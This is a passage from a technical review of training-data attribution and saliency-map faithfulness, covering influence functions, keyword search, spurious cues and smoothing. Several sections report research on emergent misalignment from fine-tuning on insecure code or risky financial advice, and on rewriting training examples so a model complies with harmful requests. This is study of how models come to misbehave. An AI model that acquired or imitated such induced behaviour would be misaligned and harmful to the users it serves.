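They trained models with the 2019 GPT-2 architecture on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of openly licensed text. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars", and counted a model as right if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. The other pairs tested reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself"), the word order of certain questions, and negative polarity items, which are words like "anymore" that need a negative context.

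The facts they used were statements linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and they counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. They removed every sentence that named both entities. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that named it alone. Their corpus covered few of the facts, so they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

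They compared three approximations of the curvature. GradSim ignores curvature and compares gradients directly. TrackStar estimates it from the average products of gradients, using both the training sentences and the test questions. The third is K-FAC. They chose it over EK-FAC because EK-FAC's extra correction hardly improved the results. All three used random projections to compress the gradients.

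To isolate the property, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong answer from its influence on the right one. A sentence about cars should affect both members of the pair above, so most of its influence cancels out. The table gives results for the largest models. Precision is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that have the property, using the best of the three approximations.

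| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, property removed | Precision in top 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "There" with quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | at most 51% |
| Question word order | 58.7% | 44.5% | at most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

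K-FAC was the best approximation for all four grammatical constructions and TrackStar for facts, while GradSim was consistently the worst.

The highest precision, 86%, was for "there" sentences, which were also the hardest construction to remove. Without them, the model still got 91.3% of the pairs right, probably because the filter missed some examples, so the 86% is based on between 68 and 87 of the 1,000 pairs. Facts were also hard to isolate, and only 52 in the first corpus and 261 in Wikipedia were ones that the full model answered correctly and the other model did not. Removing data even helped with some facts. For example, without "Warsaw" as a competing answer, a model could correctly give Prague as the Czech capital.

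With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact named only one of its two entities, and 19% named both. Sindlinger and colleagues counted only sentences that named both as hits, although they had also removed many that named one. The precision for facts therefore understates how much of the removed data the scores recovered.

Some of the other results come from normalisation. Sindlinger and colleagues divided every gradient by its length so that a few sentences with very large gradients would not dominate. This gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence, and 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Normalised scores also don't estimate the effect of removing a sentence. If one gradient is ten times as long as another and points the same way, the formula without normalisation predicts ten times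 the effect, but the two get the same normalised score.

The study used one random seed for each training budget, a single architecture, and models far smaller than current ones. It also scored only samples of about five million sentences, so it may have missed more influential sentences outside them.

### Comparison with keyword search

Searching for the words in the query is another way to find relevant training data, and it takes much less computation. BM25, a standard search formula, scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for length. Sindlinger and colleagues found that BM25 recovered reflexive pronouns perfectly, compared with 30% for the best influence method. This is probably because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting their scores leaves a search for "himself". BM25 matched the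 best influence method on question word order and did worse on everything else.

The subtraction put BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. If the right answer is "Paris is in France" and the wrong one is "Paris is in Germany", the subtraction leaves only "France", so sentences that mention France alone score about as high as those that also mention Paris. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues used only the right answer. That test is also more realistic, since someone investigating a model's output may not know which answer is right or have a matching wrong one. Removing the subtraction hardly changed the influence rankings for facts, but the rankings for reflexives and negative polarity items depended on it.

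Earlier comparisons were mixed too. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. Many of these benchmarks test whether a method finds documents that state a fact. Search methods like BM25 are built to do that and can succeed without any information about the model.

### Do attribution methods agree?

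Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of scoring training examples. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, an external model that turns texts into vectors, or keyword overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and scored 1,000 documents for each combination. Agreement between the four families of methods was low across models and tasks. In individual cases, BM25, a keyword-overlap method, often matched documents because they shared an instruction template, while the other methods more often matched similar kinds of task.

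Comparisons between gradient-based methods are harder to interpret. Rankings computed with and without the inverse Hessian had almost no rank correlation on average. Yet Schoenegger and Roth could use one method's scores to predict fairly accurately which of two documents the other method would rank higher. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

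A simpler explanation is that the separate logistic regression fitted for each test example can do little except follow the first method's order or reverse it. Its only input is the difference in that method's scores, and it has no constant term. An accuracy of 75% then means that the two methods order either about 75% of pairs the same way or about 75% the opposite way. If accuracy is high but the average correlation is near zero, the methods probably agree for some test examples and nearly reverse each other for others. A method that behaves like this can't replace one that needs more compute unless the user knows when to reverse its order.

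The same method can give different rankings depending on how it is implemented. Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC scores from compressed gradients with scores from the query batching that Grosse and colleagues used. In a small test with 16 queries per construction, the rank correlations were between 0.20 and 0.75.

### Choosing what to differentiate

The standard influence function estimates the effect on the loss for one particular text, but users often care about a general behaviour, such as flattery or giving harmful advice. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, differentiate a measure of the behaviour instead. They start with a direction $v$ in the network's activations that corresponds to a concept such as "evil", found for instance by training a linear classifier on the activations. If $a(x)$ is the activation vector for a test input, $f_v(x)=v^\top a(x)$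 measures how strongly the concept is present. The influence of a training example $z$ on it is

$$\mathcal I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta),$$

which is the usual formula with $f_v$ in place of the test loss.

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free speech. The ordinary influence function traced the answer to training data on legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while Concept Influence traced it to data on criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

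Kowal and colleagues also tested the rankings by retraining. They fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples contained a narrow kind of bad content, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. Training on such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced this effect, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

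A much simpler method, which computes $v^\top a(z)$ for each training example, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. It sometimes failed completely when the training data was unlike the test questions, as with mistakes in school mathematics, but it was the best method on a collection of real conversations. A model fine-tuned on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one fine-tuned on all of them, and its score for "evil" was 0.8 instead of 2.3. For selecting these conversations, estimating the effect of training on each example was no better than checking what the example contains.

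### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

If influence scores are faithful, deleting or reweighting the highest-ranked examples should change the model in the predicted direction. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, looking at whether the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to strengthen this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They then deleted each set or doubled its weight and fine-tuned again from the same base model, with the data in the same order.

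Neither intervention reliably had the predicted effect, and some effects were the opposite of those predicted. Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses were refusals and less often when they were answers. These changes were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score on one benchmark. Higher scores are safer, and the unmodified fine-tuning run scored 0.792.

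| Intervention | Examples that should strengthen refusal | Examples that should weaken refusal | Random examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

On this benchmark, rewriting random examples to comply did nearly as much damage as rewriting the most influential ones, although the choice of examples mattered more on several other benchmarks. Rewriting examples to refuse also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

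Luo and colleagues conclude that influential examples can affect the model in ways that reweighting does not bring out. But an influence function estimates the effect of reweighting, so the failure of reweighting is evidence against the faithfulness of the scores. The success of rewriting shows instead that high-scoring examples have instructions related to the behaviour.

Deletion also failed in a broader study, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, by Rosser and Lee (2026). They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC and several other methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and fine-tuned again. For every behaviour except refusal, removing the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing random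 ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% ranked highest for this behaviour did not make it less common.

Poor rankings may not be the main reason. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced all these behaviours except refusal, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned most of them in an earlier stage of training, and that fine-tuning on almost any conversations brings them out. If so, deleting fine-tuning examples would not remove them, whichever examples were chosen.

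They also ran a test in which the source of the behaviour was known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then removed 6,000 examples that it selected.

| Selection method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
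| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Removing the examples EK-FAC selected was barely better than removing random ones, although deletion clearly can reduce misaligned answers here. The activation method removed fewer financial examples than EK-FAC but led to half the rate of misaligned answers. The number of retrieved examples with the expected label is therefore an unreliable guide to how much they affect the model.

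### Wrong examples or indirect evidence?

When an influence function ranks a sentence about Paris alone above one about Paris and France, the ranking may be wrong, or the model may have learned from the first sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues found many examples in their top ten that lacked the property but were related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy", because "his" agrees with "the boy" in the same way. For facts, frequent mentions of France could make "France" a likely answer to any question about countries. But Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove such sentences separately, so their experiment can't show whether the model used them.

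Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five small language models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and ranked the sentences by influence using EK-FAC. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contain it (direct evidence) and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained the models from the same initial parameters with the same data order and tested them on new sentence pairs.

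Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, for every phenomenon and every model. The additional fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did, so shared words don't explain the result. The effect was also largely specific to each phenomenon, because removing one phenomenon's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3.

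Five phenomena had enough direct evidence that 60,000 sentences of it could be removed at random, and this also did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. A benchmark that accepted only direct evidence would have counted the more important sentences as incorrect. This supports the second reading for grammar and makes the 30% precision for reflexives look less like a failure.

Dai and colleagues removed a large group of training examples, as in the earlier retraining test on BERT, so their result is weak evidence about individual influence scores. They also trained from scratch, so each model could learn grammar only from the corpus they were editing. Luo and colleagues removed the same share of the data, 2.5%, without a reliable effect, but their models had learned from a much larger corpus before fine-tuning.

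The case for indirect evidence is weaker for facts. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." rank high largely because of normalisation, which is unrelated to what the model learned. The same test used for the grammatical sentences could be applied to those that name only one entity. This would mean retraining the model without the highest-scoring ones, keeping every sentence that names both entities, and checking whether the model still states the fact correctly.

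## Can these explanations reveal reliance on a spurious cue?

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) cites pneumonia classifiers that relied on the metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals. A model that relies on such a cue can still score well on held-out data because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, the test data often contain the same cue. Engineers therefore hope to find these cues with saliency maps or influence functions before anyone uses the model.

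### Planting a cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in the training data, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class only.

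To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the model switched to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Saliency maps** from gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.
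- **Concept activation**, using a method called TCAV. The user collects images that share a concept, such as a tag. TCAV finds the matching direction in the network's activations and measures how the class score responds to a move in that direction.
- **Training-point ranking** by influence functions, computed on a linear model that imitated the network.

Three measures compare saliency maps by SSIM, where 1 means identical. The first compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. The second compares the spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the cue, and a high value means the user could not tell from the map that the spurious model relies on the cue. The third, a false-alarm measure, compares the normal model's map of an image containing the cue with the same ideal map.

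### When the user knows the cue

The table gives the similarity to the ideal map for images with a hospital tag.

| Method | Hands, spurious model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

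The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For dogs, the maps in the two cases were almost indistinguishable, though some of the similarity may come from areas that are blank in both maps, which SSIM counts as agreement. With the blurred background, the spurious model's maps of hands scored only 0.13 to 0.21.

Adebayo later argued in a talk, *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, that post-hoc methods are ineffective because their scores do not faithfully reflect the effect of removing a feature. The normal models seem to be an example, since adding the tag rarely changed their predictions.

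TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms, but it did not detect the blur. Influence functions did better with the blur. For a test image containing any of the three cues, more of the training images ranked most influential contained that cue when the model relied on it than when the model did not.

But a user who already suspects a cue can directly test whether the model relies on it by adding it to some images, as Adebayo and colleagues did to sort their models. Explanations would be more valuable if they could reveal a cue that nobody suspected.

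### When the user does not know the cue

For hand X-rays without a tag, the maps from the spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, except with guided backpropagation, where it was 0.75. By the study's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so most of the maps differed. But a user usually has no normal model for comparison, and an odd-looking map of an untagged hand does not indicate that the model relies on a tag.

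TCAV's scores for legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, did not differ significantly between the two models. Influence functions could even be falsely reassuring. A common check is whether the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, and spurious models did better on it than normal ones.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings.

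| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. The study concludes that no method worked without a warning. This slightly understates the effect of SmoothGrad and TCAV, which lowered the spurious model's median rating by a point and left the normal model's unchanged. But a rating of 3 means doubt, and a tester with doubts may still approve the model. Influence functions did not help people tell the models apart.

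Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain signs of spurious cues that people can't see. They trained a classifier to judge whether a single explanation came from a spurious model. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes, and tested the classifier on explanations from 60 other models. On one dataset, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time with integrated gradients and 68% to 87% of the time with influential examples chosen by TracIn. On another, it was right 72% to 83% of the time with integrated gradients and 80% to 89% with TracIn. It often succeeded even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class.

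This shows that the explanations contain information about whether a model relies on the spurious cue. But the classifier learned from 140 models, each labelled as spurious or normal, and the cue was the same one it later had to detect. Someone with one model and no suspected cue can't train such a classifier.

### Highlighting a cue the model did not learn

The strongest recent experiment with a planted cue also concerns false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs, and trained 25 networks on each of three training sets. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it gave no information about the class. In the third, no image had it.

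The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance of scoring a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

Clark and colleagues then applied five saliency methods. Pixels under the watermark got about twice the average score regardless of the network's training set, and their scores were highest in networks trained without watermarks. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its relative score, while whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

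Some of those high scores may be faithful. The AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark, so watermarks did affect their outputs. Clark and colleagues count these high scores as errors because they require an important feature to be statistically associated with the class. That is the right standard for finding shortcuts, but it doesn't test whether the map matches the model.

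Their other result is harder to defend. When they reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values, the networks performed about as well as before. But two of the methods now gave watermarked areas lower scores than the same areas without a watermark, and integrated gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network.

These findings complicate a well-known success from 2019, in which layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The method might have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not used it. The map still usefully drew attention to the watermark, but showing that the network relied on it requires a further test.

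### Faults in the data, the model and the test images

Engineers look for other faults besides spurious cues. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) divided faults into those in the training data, the model's parameters and the test inputs. They tested saliency methods on four examples of these faults.

| Fault | Source | Did saliency maps expose it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
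| All birds on sky and all dogs in bamboo | Data | Yes, the maps emphasised the background |
| Wrong labels on 10% of training images | Data | No, the maps looked much the same with right and wrong labels |
| Random weights in the upper layers | Model | Not with guided backpropagation and similar methods |
| Images unlike the training data | Test input | Not reliably by eye |

The third result repeats the randomisation sanity checks. The fourth compares the gradient maps of two networks given pictures of clothing, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on clothing. The SSIM was 0.70, although the rank correlation was almost zero. A person would probably see two similar outlines of a shirt and notice nothing wrong.

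In a study with 54 people, participants firmly rejected a model trained on random labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about a model that relied on backgrounds, giving it a median rating of 2 with gradients or SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, on the same five-point scale. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended the model.

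Influence functions revealed the wrong labels that saliency maps had missed. For 50 mislabelled examples, a person checking the training set in order of the influence ranking would have reached each one after checking 11% of the set, on average. With 10% of the labels wrong, the average would be 5% for a perfect ranking and 50% for a random one.

### Finding mislabelled examples

This use goes back to Koh and Liang, who flipped 10% of the training labels and used influence functions to find them, as *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) recounts. The usual score is self-influence, which estimates how much an example affects the model's loss on that same example. Leaving out the sign, it is

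$$\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence, as Zhu and Cangelosi note. For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the self-influences are 9, 4, 1 and 36. Checking the number with the highest self-influence first would therefore catch the 10 if it was a typing error.

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) found over 90% of the mislabelled digits in MNIST with less than 1% false positives. At those rates, in a set of 10,000 images with 1,000 wrong labels, a person would find 900 errors by checking about 990 images, compared with about 99 errors if the 990 were chosen at random. On chest X-rays, the influence scores separated right from wrong labels less clearly.

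Inaccurate scores can still be useful for this task because only the top of the ranking matters. Doubling every score, or shuffling the order within the top 990, would leave the person with the same images to check. A correctly labelled image that ranks too high takes a little time to check, but its label stays the same. As evidence that inaccurate scores can suffice, Panda and colleagues found that with 20% of MNIST labels wrong, TracIn, which ignores curvature, identified more of the errors on average than influence functions did.

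But to find wrong labels, the scores must at least depend on the labels. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), methods that compare only the network's representations of images were close to random at finding wrong labels in CIFAR-10. A similar method was the best at finding harmful text in Li and colleagues' test, where the fault was in the text itself.

Checking the top of the list also misses errors further down. Random label flips are probably easier to find than many real mistakes. If one clinic mislabels every scan of a certain kind, each of those scans may have low self-influence because the others have the same wrong label.

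### Spotting visible artefacts

A saliency map also doesn't have to be precise to help a viewer spot a tag or watermark. The viewer only has to notice that the brightest area is in an odd place, and can then edit the image to test whether the model relies on that area.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model that learned to associate a white square in the corner with cars. In images with the square, the brightest point of the map was on the square 96% of the time for gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. In images without it, the brightest point was in the same corner 56% of the time for gradients and 92% for Grad-CAM. Maps that repeatedly highlight an empty corner could alert a user who has never seen the square, though this depends on the cue always being in the same place.

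Other methods look for patterns across many explanations. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averaged the saliency within each segment of an image, such as the sky or a road, and found shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images. The method requires the segmentation software to recognise the cue as a segment. When Adebayo and colleagues tried segmentation on their planted cues in 2022, it isolated the tag in only 25% of images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

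*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five cues in sound recordings, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The paper's method clearly identified three and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. The result is promising for finding unknown cues, but it is based on only five cases.

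Training images can reveal a spurious cue that is missing from the test image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and mistook a sheep without one for a cow. Grad-CAM could not highlight the patch because it was not in the test image. The most influential training images showed sheep with the patch, and a map of the pixels that made those images influential highlighted the patch.

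### Do people act on what the explanations show?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured whether saliency maps help people predict a model's behaviour. The study had 1,150 participants, and one of its models told huskies from wolves by the background. Participants studied examples of this model's predictions, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers for new images without maps. By the last session, they were right 63% of the time if they had studied no maps, 73% with gradients, 78% with SmoothGrad and 84% with Grad-CAM. Maps did not help participants in this way with a model's errors on ImageNet, which had no single visible cause.

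In a randomised trial, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions alone and by 9.1 points when they also saw image explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

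Better presentation may help a little. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that charts showing the size and direction of each feature's effect made a model easier to understand but only slightly increased how biased people thought it was.

The clinicians saw only three cases with biased predictions, and had to diagnose each case as well as judge the model. The participants in Colin and colleagues' study saw the same visible cue repeatedly, and their only task was to predict the model's output. Explanations may therefore be more useful to an engineer who examines many images before deployment than to a doctor who sees one patient at a time.

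## Making explanations more stable and more faithful

Researchers have tried to improve saliency maps by averaging the map over noisy copies of the input, changing the model so that its gradients vary less, and training the model from the start to support its own explanations. Averaging can be used with any model that has gradients. The other two methods are possible only while engineers can still train the model, and they produce a different model from the one engineers would otherwise have had.

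### SmoothGrad explains an averaged model

SmoothGrad averages gradients, and averaging derivatives gives the same result as differentiating the average. With enough noisy copies, the map is therefore the exact gradient of a different function, the model's average output under noise:

$$\mathbb E[\nabla f(x+\eta)]=\nabla f_\sigma(x),\qquad f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E[f(x+\eta)],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

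In the earlier example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$, noise of width 0.1 gives an averaged map of (0.53, 0.47) at (1.00, 0.99), because $x_1$ is still the larger feature in about 53% of the noisy copies. At (0.99, 1.00) the map is (0.47, 0.53), so it barely changes between the two inputs. But the map describes a different function, which nobody uses to make predictions. That function's value at (1.00, 0.99) is 1.05 instead of 1.00, because noise raises the larger of two numbers on average.

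Whether this makes the map less faithful depends on the change the user cares about. The table shows how far each map's prediction is from the actual change in the original function.

| Change to the input (1.00, 0.99) | Error of the gradient | Error of SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower $x_1$ by 0.005 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Random noise of width 0.1 (root mean square) | 0.094 | 0.067 |
| Set $x_1$ to 0 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
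| Set $x_2$ to 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

The gradient is exact for the tiny change, and SmoothGrad is off by nearly half of it. For random noise SmoothGrad does better, and in fact no other set of scores could do better. If the changes are Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$, the scores with the lowest infidelity are the least-squares slopes of the output on the noise, and a standard identity for the normal distribution (Stein's lemma) shows that these equal the averaged gradient:

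$$\phi^*=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\eta\,f(x+\eta)\big]=\mathbb E[\nabla f(x+\eta)].$$

So the noise width determines what size of input change the smoothed saliency map describes. A user who wants to know about changes of around 10% of the pixel range should smooth with noise of about that width.

In practice the average is only an estimate. With 50 copies, each entry of the map in this example has a random error of about 0.07, which is slightly larger than the true average's change of 0.06 between the two inputs. Reusing the same noise for both inputs removes most of this problem.

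*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some of SmoothGrad's noisy copies contain values no image could have. For instance, a pixel that is already fully white exceeds the maximum in half the copies. The paper calls the result "inherent noise" and puts its share as high as 12.6%. Like deletion tests, SmoothGrad therefore has the weakness of relying partly on the model's response to inputs unlike its training data.

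### What smoothing gives up

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the stability of an explanation depends on the stability of the model, so a stable model already has stable explanations. They also prove that combining an unstable model with a smoothing kernel always makes its explanations more stable but can make them less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

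Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, studied stability across training runs. Their upper bound on how much a map depends on any one training example shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. But their upper bound on what they call the fidelity error, the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient, grows in proportion to $\sigma$.

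In their main experiment, they trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 highest-scored pixels in each network's map of the same test image. Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap between the two maps, from about 57 pixels to about 109, compared with 5 for random maps, but nearly four-fifths of the top pixels still differed. For a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer, smoothing raised the overlap from about 24 pixels to about 64.

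These results don't show that smoothing made the maps worse at predicting what the networks do. If fidelity means closeness to the plain gradient, any method that changes the gradient loses fidelity by definition, even when it predicts larger changes better. The two networks may also rely on different pixels, in which case a faithful method should give them different maps. Ye and Farnia, like Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, accept that debugging a model calls for less stability than studying the phenomenon behind the data.

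Some researchers doubt that stability and faithfulness conflict. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) smooths explanations by sampling them repeatedly and applying a statistical test. This slightly lowered the faithfulness of some methods on the usual measures but raised it substantially on the paper's new measures of "robust faithfulness". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones. Searching among robust explanations can be reasonable, because an explanation that vanishes under faint noise is a poor guide to anything but infinitesimal changes. But robustness is not a sufficient test of faithfulness, since a map that is the same for every input is perfectly robust.

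### Reducing the model's curvature

If the model itself varies smoothly, the plain gradient needs no averaging. Let $K$ be the largest curvature of the score $f$ near an input, measured by the Hessian over the inputs. For any small enough change $\delta$,

$$\|\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\|\le K\|\delta\|,\qquad \big|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)^\top\delta\big|\le \tfrac12 K\|\delta\|^2 .$$

The left inequality limits how much the map can change (stability), and the right one limits how wrong the gradient can be about the effect of the change (faithfulness). Reducing $K$ tightens both limits. If an engineer cuts the curvature to a quarter, the gradient stays within the same error limit for changes twice as large.

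One way to reduce curvature is to replace ReLU with softplus,

$$\text{softplus}(u)=\frac1\beta\ln\big(1+e^{\beta u}\big),$$

which rounds off the corner of ReLU and comes closer to it as $\beta$ grows. The maximum of two numbers equals $x_2+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, so the same replacement gives a rounded maximum. The table shows what happens to its gradient at (1.00, 0.99).

| Model | Output | Gradient | Predicted fall if $x_1$ becomes 0 | Actual fall |
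| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 1.00 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Rounded, $\beta=10$ | 1.06 | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Rounded, $\beta=1$ | 1.69 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.38 |

With $\beta=10$ the gradient is almost the same as SmoothGrad's map of the original function, but it is now the exact gradient of the model in use, because the model itself has been smoothed. The gradient still badly overestimates the effect of removing $x_1$. With $\beta=1$ it predicts this effect much more closely, but the model no longer computes anything like a maximum. A model this smooth may do badly on tasks that need sharp distinctions.

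In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained image networks that differed only in the smoothness of their activation function. They measured the average spatial frequency of each map, which is higher for more speckled maps. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the frequency of the plain gradient map was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with softplus (in scaled units). SmoothGrad changed the frequency by 0.104 for the ReLU network but by only 0.005 for the softplus network. The softplus network's plain gradient map was therefore less speckled than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and there was almost no speckle left for averaging to remove.

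Mehrpanah and colleagues use this change in frequency as a proxy for unfaithfulness. The proxy is loose, since two equally speckled maps can highlight different places, and neither the frequency nor its change measures what happens when someone alters the highlighted pixels. Their comparison also doesn't show how much accuracy smooth networks might lose. Those networks trained more slowly, so the researchers stopped training at a preset accuracy for each dataset.

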